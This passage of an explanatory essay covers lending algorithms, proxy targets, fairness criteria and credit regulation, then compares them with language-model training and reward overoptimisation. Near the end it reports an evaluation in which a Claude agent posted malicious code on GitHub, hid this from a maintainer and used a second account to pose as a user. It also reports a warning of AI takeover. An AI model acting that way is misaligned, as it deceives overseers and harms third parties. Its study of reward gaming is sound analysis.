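Judged by long-run profit, the examiners were biased against immigrants (by £570) and older applicants (by £348), but there was no sign of bias against women. They refused people who would have earned the lender far more than some of those they accepted. Default was the measure that affected the examiners' pay, and Dobbie and colleagues found no bias by that measure, since none of the differences in default was statistically significant.

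The default results are imprecise, so "no bias" slightly overstates them. Marginal older borrowers defaulted 14.4 percentage points less often than younger ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35 points less to 6 points more. The examiners could have been quite biased against older people even by the short-run measure.

Another comparison gives clearer evidence that the examiners were responding to their pay. Dobbie and colleagues trained one model to predict default on the first loan and another to predict long-run profit, then compared both with the examiners by contraction, the method from the bail study. The second most lenient fifth of examiners refused 8.5 percentage points more of their applicants than the most lenient fifth, which cut the default rate by 2.3 points. Refusing people at random would have cut it by about 0.2 points, and following the default model would have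 cut it by 4.8. But the examiners' extra refusals reduced profit by £29 per applicant, whereas following the profit model would have raised it by £38. The examiners were somewhat better than chance at spotting early defaults but worse than chance at predicting long-run profit.

Longer-serving examiners were slightly better than newer ones at avoiding defaults but did worse on profit, as one would expect if people gradually learn what their bonus depends on.

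Immigrants and older applicants suffered from this because they were better long-run customers than their risk of early default suggested. Among applicants with the same predicted risk, predicted profit was £38 higher for immigrants than for native-born applicants, and £24 higher for older applicants than for younger ones. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that immigrants and older applicants had less cash to fall back on, so one bad month was more likely to cause a default, but the researchers lacked the data on income and spending to check. Prejudice seems a less likely explanation, since immigrants usually met examiners of their own background and the examiners tended to be older.

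### Copying the examiners means copying their bonus

A model trained to copy these examiners would copy the effects of their pay scheme as well as their judgement. It would keep refusing profitable immigrants, and could still score very well on agreement with the examiners. The lender wanted long-run profit but had paid its staff for something else, so anyone studying the model's decisions might wrongly conclude that the lender was prejudiced or had deliberately chosen a cautious policy.

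Training on outcomes wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Lenders may be tempted to use first-loan default as the target because they can record it within months. A model trained to predict it would apply the examiners' criterion without copying their decisions. It would probably avoid early defaults better than the examiners do and still reject many of the same immigrants.

The lender would have to train on long-run profit instead, and Dobbie and colleagues simulated this. In the 2018 working paper of the same title (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues), lending by predicted long-run profit earned £157 (58%) more per applicant than the examiners did on marginal decisions. Across all applicants the gain was £53 (30%). The 2021 version gives £163 (61%) and £55 (21%). The overall gain in pounds hardly changed, but its percentage fell because the working paper evidently divided it by the average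 profit per applicant, £177, and the later version by the average per borrower, £267.

These simulated gains are probably too high. To get them, the researchers imputed profits for people who never borrowed, assuming that the model predicted those profits perfectly and that the examiners had no useful private information. Estimating the gain from contraction, which was £38, takes much less guesswork, as it did in the bail study. That gain fell only to £33 when the researchers withheld nationality, age and gender from the model.

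The lender might have gained something by keeping its examiners and changing their bonus. Dobbie and colleagues cite studies in which paying loan officers by volume led to riskier loans, and another in which aligning their incentives with the bank's led to better decisions. High turnover would make this hard for the British lender, but a commercial bank whose managers stay for years could reasonably try it before buying a model.

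### One employee sells, another rates

The British bonus gave each examiner a reason to make more loans and a reason to avoid early defaults. At Harding and Vasconcelos's bank, loan officers have the first aim and rating managers have the second. Harding and Vasconcelos think this explains why the managers raised the assessed risk more often than they lowered it. A manager who underestimates a firm's risk may be blamed if it defaults, while one who overestimates the risk may lose the bank a good customer without anyone noticing. But the scorecard may also have been too optimistic, in which case the managers were right to correct it.

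The division of roles also affects which firms appear in the record. Loan officers know that a manager will rate every deal, so they look for firms likely to get a good rating. A model trained on the record would learn what cautious managers thought of firms that loan officers expected to pass. It might do much worse if the bank used it to screen every firm that applied through a website.

The bank's lending policy comes from the tension between loan officers, whose job is to find business, and managers, who are more cautious. A copy of the managers would capture only the caution, and a copy of the officers would have the opposite bias, so neither would reflect what the bank wants. The officers could also adapt to a copy of the managers. If they learned which facts in a file improved the rating, they could look for firms with those features, and no manager would be there to notice that the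 new deals were worse than they looked.

### Who gains when algorithms lend?

Lending by predicted profit would have given more loans to the immigrants whom the British examiners refused. It's much less clear that those loans would have helped them. Dobbie and colleagues define long-run profit as everything a borrower paid minus everything the lender paid out, so the £767 the lender made on a marginal immigrant is also what borrowing cost that person. The loan may have been worth it if it kept the electricity on. Dobbie and colleagues say the welfare effects of such expensive credit are largely unknown, and they don't try to estimate them.

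Recent studies of automated lending give more evidence on who gets a loan. American lenders often judge small businesses by the owner's personal credit score, which rewards a long history of repaying debt and so favours older owners. Some lenders also use cash-flow data, a record of the money going in and out of the firm's bank account. *Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs* (Hair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) compares different lenders' decisions on the same firm, using data from a platform that sends each application to several lenders. Using cash-flow data raised the approval rate for owners under 40 by 2.4 percentage points relative to older owners, a substantial gain given that lenders approved only about 20% of applications on average.

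The cash-flow lenders don't seem to have done this by taking reckless risks. Younger owners' firms were no less likely to survive when their applications went to these lenders, although Hair and colleagues couldn't see whether the platform's borrowers repaid. Better data also need not hurt older owners, who would lose loans to younger ones only if lenders had a fixed amount to lend.

The prediction method may matter as well as the data. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study of consumer lending, found that a machine-learning model using both credit records and cash-flow data had the highest approval rates overall and for most groups, at most levels of risk. A machine-learning model using credit records alone generally came second.

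The evidence on prices is more mixed. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) summarises a 2022 mortgage study that found machine learning expands credit overall but can widen interest rate gaps between racial groups.

Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 loans that the online lender approved and priced without human involvement in 2019. The lender earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. By the same reasoning as in the British study, a group that earns the lender more is paying too much for its level of risk. The algorithm therefore favoured Black borrowers and men, and overcharged women.

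The likely cause is that the lender's model underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. The lender kept its risk scores secret, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same inputs and found that it made both errors. Adding race and gender to the model corrected them, though American law forbids lenders to do this. The correction would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

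A change that made the algorithm more accurate, and fairer by the profit test, would thus have left Black applicants with fewer and more expensive loans. A lender with the social aim of increasing credit to Black borrowers might prefer the less accurate model. (Coots and colleagues had to infer race and gender from names and addresses, and their test can't detect unfair refusals.)

Even a borrower who gets a loan at a fair price and never defaults may end up worse off. Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2025) studied American credit cards in *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare*. About 12% of cards get a higher limit each year, and banks start about 80% of these increases themselves, often by algorithm. Each quarter they raise the limits of almost 4% of customers who carry debt from month to month, but only 2% of those who always pay in full. Requests from customers don't explain the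 gap, because both groups ask for and receive increases at the same rate. Bord and colleagues couldn't see the banks' algorithms, but customers who carry debt are also the most profitable. After an increase, customers' debt rises by about 30% of the extra limit, even among those who were nowhere near their old limit.

Whether this harms customers depends on why they borrow more. Bord and colleagues built a model with two kinds of household, one of which struggles with self-control. In the model, banning credit limit increases for customers who carry debt improves average welfare as much as a 1.1% rise in consumption would, though households with good self-control lose slightly because they have less credit to draw on in hard times. Britain has a similar ban for customers in persistent debt. Canada instead requires the customer's consent, which in the model works about as well, but only if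 people know they struggle with self-control.

The 1.1% figure depends on how common self-control problems are, which the researchers had to infer from overall borrowing patterns. The conflict of interest exists whatever the exact figure, because a customer who regrets the extra debt but keeps paying the interest counts as a success by both of the bank's usual measures, default and profit.

Lending algorithms can also affect people who never deal with the lender. *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024) studied the automated systems that American mortgage lenders adopted in the 1990s and found effects on credit and house prices that went well beyond faster processing. If easier mortgages push up house prices, existing owners gain and later buyers pay more, whichever lender they use.

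Researchers know least about the people whom algorithms refuse. *Mindsets and Management* (2025), on machine-learning lenders in low- and middle-income countries, found no research on applicants judged not creditworthy. It adds that even for borrowers, a net benefit "is not a given". Lenders have little reason to track refused applicants, who produce neither defaults nor profits. To include them in its criterion, a bank would first have to pay someone to follow them up.

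## Ways to combine several goals in one criterion

A lender that followed up with the people it refused would learn how its decisions affected them. It would still have to decide how much weight to give their interests relative to its profit, and the same problem arises with any two of its goals.

The six-firm example can show the main ways to combine several goals. Suppose the bank wants to make money and also to support B and F, perhaps because they are minority-owned or are big employers in poor towns. The bank can still make only three loans.

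### Putting a price on support

The bank could decide that each loan to a supported firm is worth *w* to it, on top of any profit, and choose the three loans with the highest total of

expected profit + *w* × number of supported firms funded

This is a weighted sum, and *w* is the most profit the bank would give up to make one more such loan.

| Value of each supported loan (*w*) | Firms funded | Expected profit | Expected defaults |
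|---|---|---|---|
| Below 420 | C, D, E | 2,440 | 0.23 |
| 420 to 560 | B, D, E | 2,020 | 0.22 |
| Above 560 | B, D, F | 1,460 | 0.32 |

The bank expects to earn 700 from C and 280 from B, so B replaces C on the list once *w* exceeds the difference, 420. E is then the weakest firm on the list, and F replaces it once *w* exceeds 560.

The bank may also want to avoid defaults for reasons other than profit. Expected profit already includes the 5,000 that the bank loses on each default, so a separate weight should cover only harm to other people, or the bank will count the same loss twice. If it adds 2,000 per default for the harm to a firm's owners, E becomes the weakest of C, D and E, because it is twice as likely to default as C. B then displaces E rather than C once *w* exceeds 360, and F gets a loan only if *w* exceeds 800. A bank that changes its weight on defaults may therefore have to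 reconsider its weight on support.

### Setting a limit instead

The bank can maximise one goal, such as profit, subject to limits on the others. If it must fund at least one supported firm, it chooses B, D and E, with a profit of 2,020 and 0.22 expected defaults. Any *w* between 420 and 560 gives the same choice, but many people would find it easier to state the limit than to name a value for *w*.

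The two methods can lead to different decisions when the applicants change. A fixed weight limits how much the bank will give up to fund a supported firm, while a quota requires the same number of supported firms whatever the cost. Suppose that next month the only supported firm would earn the bank 50 and would displace a firm that would earn 700. Funding it would cost the bank 650, so a bank with a fixed *w* of 500 would turn it down, but a bank with a quota of one would have to fund it.

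Exceeding a quota also earns no credit. In the example, a second supported loan would cost the bank another 560, but a bank with a quota of one would not make the loan even if it cost only 5.

Limits can lead to choices that no weights would produce. If the bank caps expected defaults at 0.14, the most profitable set is A, B and D, which earns 1,454. A weighted sum ranks A above C only if the extra weight on each default is above about 16,900, and D above C only if it is below about 9,300. No weight meets both conditions, and changing *w* doesn't affect these rankings because A, C and D are not supported firms.

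The weighted sum may not be missing anything here. A bank that tossed a coin to choose between A, B, C and B, C, D would also average 0.14 expected defaults, with an average profit of 1,567. A bank that makes thousands of loans can mix its policies this way, so the difference matters mainly when there are few decisions.

### Options that nothing beats

The bank can also put off choosing weights or limits and first discard every set of loans for which another set does better on at least one goal and no worse on the others. Economists call the remaining sets the Pareto front, or frontier. Rosenfeld and Xu define it for a whole economy as the set of states in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

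There are 20 ways to choose three firms out of six. If the goals are profit, few defaults and support, nine of them are on the frontier.

| Firms funded | Supported firms | Expected profit | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, E | 0 | 2,440 | 0.23 |
| A, C, D | 0 | 1,874 | 0.15 |
| B, D, E | 1 | 2,020 | 0.22 |
| B, C, D | 1 | 1,960 | 0.17 |
| A, B, D | 1 | 1,454 | 0.14 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1,174 | 0.11 |
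| B, D, F | 2 | 1,460 | 0.32 |
| B, C, F | 2 | 1,180 | 0.29 |
| A, B, F | 2 | 674 | 0.26 |

A table like this can show a manager where a small loss on one goal would bring a large gain on another, which the winning set alone would not reveal. With a quota of one supported firm, for example, the bank would fund B, D and E. Funding C instead of E would cut expected defaults by almost a quarter and reduce profit by only 60.

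The managers chose A, C and F, a combination that is not in the table. Like the combination of B, D and E, it includes one supported firm, but it earns 1,094 instead of 2,020 and has 0.27 expected defaults instead of 0.22. It is therefore worse for any positive weights the bank puts on profit and avoided defaults. The invented values could justify this choice when F was the only supported firm, but they no longer can, because they would now lead the managers to fund B instead of A.

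This verdict holds only if the list of goals is complete. Suppose F runs the last grocery shop in its town, so the bank has a reason to support it that doesn't apply to B. The managers' choice of A, C and F would then be on the frontier, because none of the other nine sets that include F beats it on both profit and defaults.

Each goal the bank adds can bring more options onto the frontier. With only profit and defaults as goals, the frontier contains six sets of loans, and including support as a goal adds three more. With enough goals, almost any decision could be on the frontier, so the method is most useful when the bank has few goals.

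### Adding up people's gains

The goals so far have been the bank's, but a welfare criterion can also count other people. Economists often express such a criterion as a social welfare function, a formula in which a number called utility represents each person's gain or loss. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose using these functions to make algorithms fair. They mention that the people affected by a bank's mortgage decisions could include its shareholders and the wider community, but for simplicity they count only the applicants.

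The utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility, so it doesn't matter who gains. The maximin function looks only at the person who is worst off, an idea based on the work of John Rawls. Between them is a family of functions called alpha fairness:

*W* = Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α)

*u*ᵢ is the utility of person *i*. When α is 0, the function is the sum of the utilities. As α rises, a gain to someone who has little counts for more than the same gain to someone who has a lot, and as α grows without limit, the function approaches maximin. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms of the utilities replaces it, a case called proportional fairness.

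In one of their tests, Chen and Hooker define an applicant's utility as the amount lent multiplied by the chance of repayment. For example, a bank has 100 to lend, and two applicants each want all of it. One has a 90% chance of repaying and the other 60%, so the full loan would give the first a utility of 90 and the second a utility of 60.

| Welfare function | Loan to the safer applicant | Loan to the riskier applicant | Total utility |
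|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (α = 0) | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Alpha fairness (α = 0.5) | 60 | 40 | 78 |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Maximin | 40 | 60 | 72 |

Proportional fairness splits the money equally regardless of risk. The logarithm of *p* × *d*, where *p* is the chance of repayment and *d* is the loan, equals log *p* + log *d*, and the bank can't change log *p* by lending more. Maximin gives the riskier applicant the larger loan, since that person needs more money to reach the same expected utility.

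This is odd advice for a bank. It follows partly from the definition of utility, under which a borrower who defaults ends up with nothing, just like someone the bank refused. But Chen and Hooker call defaults devastating to home buyers. If default leaves people worse off than refusal does, lending more to the applicant most likely to default is a poor way to help.

They also describe a function that equalises utilities unless doing so lowers the total too much. It treats everyone within Δ of the worst-off person as equally badly off. In the example, equalising the two applicants' utilities lowers the total by 18, from 90 to 72. A bank that set Δ above 18 would equalise them, and one that set it below 18 would give all the money to the safer applicant. Managers may find Δ easier to discuss than α because it is in the same units as the utilities.

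### What changed in the loan decisions

Chen and Hooker tried four of these functions on the credit records of 1,000 Germans. Of the 548 people under 35, 65% had good credit, compared with 76% of the 452 older people. Chen and Hooker trained a logistic regression on 800 people, treated the other 200 as new applicants, and repeated this with five random splits.

Without any welfare function, the model approved 70% of the younger applicants and 82% of the older ones. Some of that gap reflects the real difference in credit, but even among applicants with good credit, the model approved 82% of the younger ones and 91% of the older ones.

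The researchers then gave each applicant a random loan request of up to 100 and the bank a budget of 5,000, about half of what the applicants wanted. The utilitarian function gave the older group a larger share of what it had asked for. Proportional fairness made the two groups' shares more equal, although the algorithm wasn't given the applicants' age groups. As the two-applicant example shows, it did so by disregarding the predictions of who would repay. Chen and Hooker acknowledge a loss of efficiency. Under both functions the bank does best by lending its whole budget, so the loss must have come from lending more of the money to people who were less likely to repay.

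They also trained the model with each welfare function added to the usual loss function, and varied the weight on welfare. With a small weight, proportional fairness and maximin narrowed the gaps between young and old, while the utilitarian function and alpha fairness with α = 0.5 barely did. With larger weights, all four narrowed the gaps, and accuracy fell only slightly. So the weight on welfare could matter as much as the choice of welfare function. Both results come from a small dataset with made-up loan requests, and neither includes an estimate of what the bank would lose.

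The approach is attractive partly because its users don't have to decide in advance which groups deserve protection, though they still have to define utility carefully.

### Inferring the weights or asking for them

Rosenfeld and Xu say that a "social planner", a real or imaginary person who represents society's preferences, chooses the weights in a welfare function. A bank's shareholders, directors, managers, customers and regulators may all want different weights, and the bank has no social planner to choose among them.

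One way to set the weights is to infer them from past decisions. If the managers had funded B, D and E, and cared only about profit and support, their *w* would be between 420 and 560. More decisions would narrow the range. This method appeals to people who think staff know their employer's priorities better than they can explain them.

But inferring the managers' values from their decisions works only if they predict accurately. Suppose they care only about profit but wrongly believe that C has a 15% chance of default, when its real chance is 5%. They would expect to earn only 100 from C and would fund B instead. An analyst who assumed they knew the real risk would conclude that they valued supporting B at more than 420. If the bank then built that value into an algorithm, the managers' mistake about C would affect how the algorithm judged every firm.

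Inference can also fail completely. For example, no positive weights can explain the managers' actual choice of A, C and F. When staff respond to pay incentives, as the British loan examiners did, the inferred weights will reflect the bonus scheme.

The bank could instead show managers the files for B and C, tell them what each loan is expected to earn, and ask which they would fund. It could then raise or lower C's expected profit until they changed their minds. Because the bank gives them the expected profits, it can't mistake their errors about risk for preferences. This would work better than asking an abstract question such as "How important is supporting local firms?", which people can answer generously without giving anything up.

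The survey result depends heavily on who answers. Members of the public don't bear the bank's losses and might ask for a high *w*, while shareholders might prefer zero. A survey can measure how far apart the two groups are, but not which group's preference should be used.

Stated weights seem the better starting point for a bank, with inferred ones as a check. Stating such trade-offs is practical, since the online lender that Coots and colleagues studied had already written down the return it wanted at each level of expected loss. If a bank's managers say that a supported loan is worth 500 but keep rejecting ones that would cost 100, the bank should find out why before it automates either the stated value or the one their decisions imply. Showing the managers the frontier would help them see what their stated weights lead to and revise those weights, which is close to what Ludwig and colleagues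 mean by a considered judgement.

### A regulator who wants something else

Even if everyone in a bank agrees on how to weigh its goals, its regulator may weigh them differently. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator whose aims differ from the lender's and who can't fully understand the lender's credit model, since a modern one can have too many parameters for anyone to read. The regulator sees only a simple summary of the model, such as how the credit score varies with a few important facts about borrowers.

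The regulator could allow only models simple enough to understand completely. The lender could then not pursue its own aims unnoticed, but it would also predict repayment less accurately, which may hurt both sides. Blattner and colleagues prove that this restriction can be the best policy only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the disagreement between regulator and lender. This usually means that the disagreement is very large or a simple model predicts nearly as well as a complex one.

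Alternatively, the regulator could allow complex models and set limits on the summary. It then has to decide whether the summary should use the facts that best explain the scores on average (a general-purpose summary) or those most closely related to whatever the regulator and lender disagree about (a targeted summary).

Blattner and colleagues tested these policies on American credit records. A lender trained a boosted-tree model on more than 200,000 borrowers, using over 500 facts about each. The regulator wanted similar approval rates for minority and non-minority applicants.

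| Policy | Gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple, transparent model only | about 3.5 points |
| Complex model, general-purpose summary | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, targeted summary | close to zero |

The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse than the complex models, which still predicted it well under either kind of summary. Both sides would therefore prefer a complex model with a limit to a simple one. In the terms of the six-firm example, the simple model is not on the frontier. The lender would presumably still prefer to have no restriction.

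In another test, the regulator worried about how the lender's scores would perform in a bad economy. The targeted summary then focused on facts that indicate how repayment changes with the economy, and complex models again beat simple ones.

This can work even if the regulator and the lender disagree about the weights, but the regulator needs to know what they disagree about. A summary designed to reveal racial gaps, for example, may not reveal that a lender is also taking too much risk.

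### What American lenders may count

A regulator can act on a goal only if the law recognises it, and in 2026 American agencies stopped pursuing the goal in Blattner and colleagues' first test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers both business and personal loans, has banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status since 1974, and by race, religion, national origin, age and some other characteristics since 1976. The ban is a limit, so no amount of extra profit makes it lawful to refuse a firm because of its owner's race.

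For almost 50 years, the regulation that implements the Act also recognised claims of disparate impact, in which a policy that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage without a legitimate business reason. An algorithm could break this rule even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, removed the rule in April 2026. Under its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since July 21, a neutral policy is unlawful only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis.

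The legal dispute is about how to read the Act, whose text doesn't mention effects. When the Federal Reserve wrote the original rule in 1977, it relied on congressional committee reports, one of which said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The CFPB now gives priority to the text. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for this Act.

Courts may restore the old rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026, but according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, they didn't ask the judge to suspend the changes in the meantime. Written arguments in that case will continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed another suit in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

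The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Home loans are different because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026 the housing department, HUD, proposed dropping its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the matter to the courts, but the proposal wouldn't overturn that ruling. Leung (2026), writing for a compliance firm, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states that still recognise disparate impact. A national lender therefore still has good reason to check how its algorithm affects different groups.

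### Can a bank favour minority-owned firms?

The April rule also affects a bank that wants to put a positive weight on minority ownership. The Act exempts special purpose credit programmes, which lend to groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit, from its ban. Until July 2026, a for-profit lender could, under certain conditions, reserve such a programme for people of a particular race or sex. The rule forbids for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

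They may still use other protected characteristics, such as age or religion, but only with evidence that, without the programme, each participant would be refused credit *because of* that characteristic. A bank with such evidence about its own lending would come close to admitting that it discriminates.

In August, seven federal agencies, including the CFPB and the Department of Justice, withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged these programmes. In their notice, the *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026), they tell lenders not to rely on it. The Federal Reserve withdrew the statement separately, according to Cooley's *Federal Agencies Rescind Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs*. Some banks had already closed their programmes, as Place (2026) reports in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official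 ban*. ICBA, a community banks' association that had opposed the new eligibility rules, repeats in *Agencies rescind SPCP statement* (2026) its view that the rules make the programmes less effective at extending credit to underserved areas.

So if B and F are minority-owned and a for-profit American bank supports them for that reason, it would very likely break the law by using *w*, or a quota, in its lending decisions. It could still favour them for being new, or for creating jobs in a poor town, if that was its real reason. If it chose poor towns as a way of reaching minority owners, the same formula would count as discrimination. Whether an algorithm is legal can therefore depend on why the bank chose its weights.

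The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposed rule, most of them from individuals. It then adopted the rule exactly as proposed, which suggests that an agency can ask the public about weights without having to use the answers.

Outsiders will also find it harder to infer what weights small-business lenders use. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises another rule, published in May 2026, that removed prices and reasons for refusal from the data these lenders must report.

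### Credit scoring in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates how lenders build and monitor their models more than which goals they pursue. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, it classes as high-risk any software that assesses people's creditworthiness or gives them a credit score, except for software that detects fraud. The duties for such systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the new date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

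According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor, the duties include managing risks, keeping technical documentation, registering the system in an EU database and passing a conformity assessment. The law firm Cobalt adds that monitoring has to continue after the system is on the market. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. This could help a European lender run checks like those of Coots and colleagues without guessing borrowers' race.

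None of these duties specifies how much profit a lender should give up for fewer defaults or wider access to credit. The credit-scoring category also covers only natural persons, so it appears to exclude models that rate companies, such as the one trained on the American bank managers' ratings.

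## The same choice in training and testing general-purpose AI models

Lenders usually train their models on loan files, but a bank could also give a file to a general-purpose language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6. The developers of these models face the same choice as the bank. They can train a model to write what people would write or to produce answers that score well, and in practice they do the first and then the second.

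### Learning from text, then from scores

Models are first trained to imitate a very large collection of human writing. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the word that actually came next, so it does best by predicting what people write. Developers then usually train it the same way on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, often written by people.

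This penalty favours copying people's errors. Suppose that 70% of texts correctly say that a loan secured on property can lose money, and 30% say that it can't. A model that gives the true statement a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gave it 99% would be more truthful, but its penalty would be 1.39. If the developer always takes the model's most likely answer, the minority's mistake disappears, much as a model of the judge drops a manager's occasional lapses, but a mistake that most writers share remains.

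In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from people, developers usually ask them to compare two answers at a time. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then scores far more answers than people could read. Typically, if it scores two answers *r*₁ and *r*₂, its estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the first is

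1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

If a reward model scores one answer 2 points above another, it gives an 88% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training with a reward model is still partly imitation, since the model copies people's verdicts, but people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. An automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works, doesn't need their verdicts.

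### Go without human games

In the board game Go, how closely a program matches expert moves can differ greatly from how well it plays. DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. Before each move, a search explored how the game might continue and usually found a better move than the neural network's first choice. The network then learned to predict the move the search had chosen and the eventual winner. It was still copying, but it copied the program's own moves after further search, which is rather like training a bank's model on considered judgements.

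After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network, which picked the professional's move only about half the time. Yet AlphaGo Zero, which had taught itself, was beating the human-trained player within a day. Judging the two networks by their agreement with professionals would have favored the weaker player.

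Go suits this method unusually well because the rules determine who won, games end quickly, and losing does no harm. A bank that tried to learn lending from scratch this way would have to make many bad loans and wait years for the results.

### A reward for the right answer

Mathematics and programming share some of Go's advantages, because a computer can check many of the answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train a model called R1-Zero. The model had already learned from ordinary text, but it got no human demonstrations of how to reason through a problem. It made repeated attempts at problems with known answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

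The training method compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. If 4 out of 16 are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. A correct attempt is then 1.73 standard deviations above the average and a wrong one 0.58 below it, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds now and then, and imitation is what gets it that far. (Cowgill's biased screeners posed a similar problem, since an algorithm could learn from their records only if they had made some exceptions.)

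During this training, R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the rewards omitted the goal of readability, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

For the final model, R1, the researchers started with some readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. They found that this reward slightly lowered performance but kept it for the sake of readability, much as a bank might accept a lower return to support a firm. Overall, R1 still scored 79.8% in mathematics, according to Nature Asia, a little above R1-Zero.

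R1 had several rounds of both rewards and imitation, so comparing it with R1-Zero doesn't cleanly test one method against the other. The comparison does suggest that a few demonstrations can supply what a narrow reward leaves out without losing much of what the reward achieved.

A technique from 2026 makes the two harder to distinguish. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, as Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* "Distillation" usually means training a model to imitate another model's output, but in SDPO the model imitates itself with the benefit of hindsight.

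### A higher score for a worse answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model to give answers that earn a higher reward, but the reward is a proxy for the quality of the answer. Suppose an applicant asks a bank's language model whether they can afford a loan. After imitation training, the model gives a careful answer 90% of the time and a breezy "yes" 10% of the time. Human raters prefer good news, so the reward model trained on their ratings scores the careful answer 1 and the breezy one 3.

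Developers often subtract a penalty when the model drifts away from how it behaved after imitation. If training finds the best compromise, the new probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

*p*(*y*)·e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

where *p*(*y*) is its probability before reinforcement learning, *r*(*y*) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Careful answers | Breezy answers | Average score |
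|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 90% | 10% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 77% | 23% | 1.46 |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 86% | 2.72 |

The average score more than doubles while the advice gets worse, so someone who saw only the last column would think training was going well. A strong penalty limits how much the advice worsens by keeping the model close to human writing, including its errors. If β were very large, training would reduce to pure imitation of human writing.

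Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek ran into this problem with R1. Late in its training, they added a reward model that scored how helpful its answers were. When they trained on that score for too long, it kept rising but R1 got worse at competitive programming. They therefore used preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. This is good evidence that the effect is real, because they measured programming ability separately from the reward. They could do that only because a computer can check answers to programming problems. If R1 had become worse at giving advice, its developers might not have noticed.

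Automatic checks are harder to fool than a reward model, but they cover only what somebody thought to include, so a program can pass every test its developer wrote and still fail for a customer.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training on human preferences, gave a much more serious warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sees "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Part of the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

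Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. While trying to complete a challenge, a Claude agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done. It also created a second account and used it to pose as an ordinary user and argue that the request was reasonable.

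One incident can't support a three-year forecast, and Christiano's date is a judgement about systems nobody has built yet. But the incident shows that an agent can pursue a narrow objective by means its developers would have forbidden had they thought of them. An agent that can send messages and write software has many more ways to exploit a bad target than a lender's model for predicting defaults, which can do so only through its predictions.

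In the introduction to his interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) says Christiano expects closing loopholes and building better graders to work for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling an AI far more capable than people.

### Why not just copy people?

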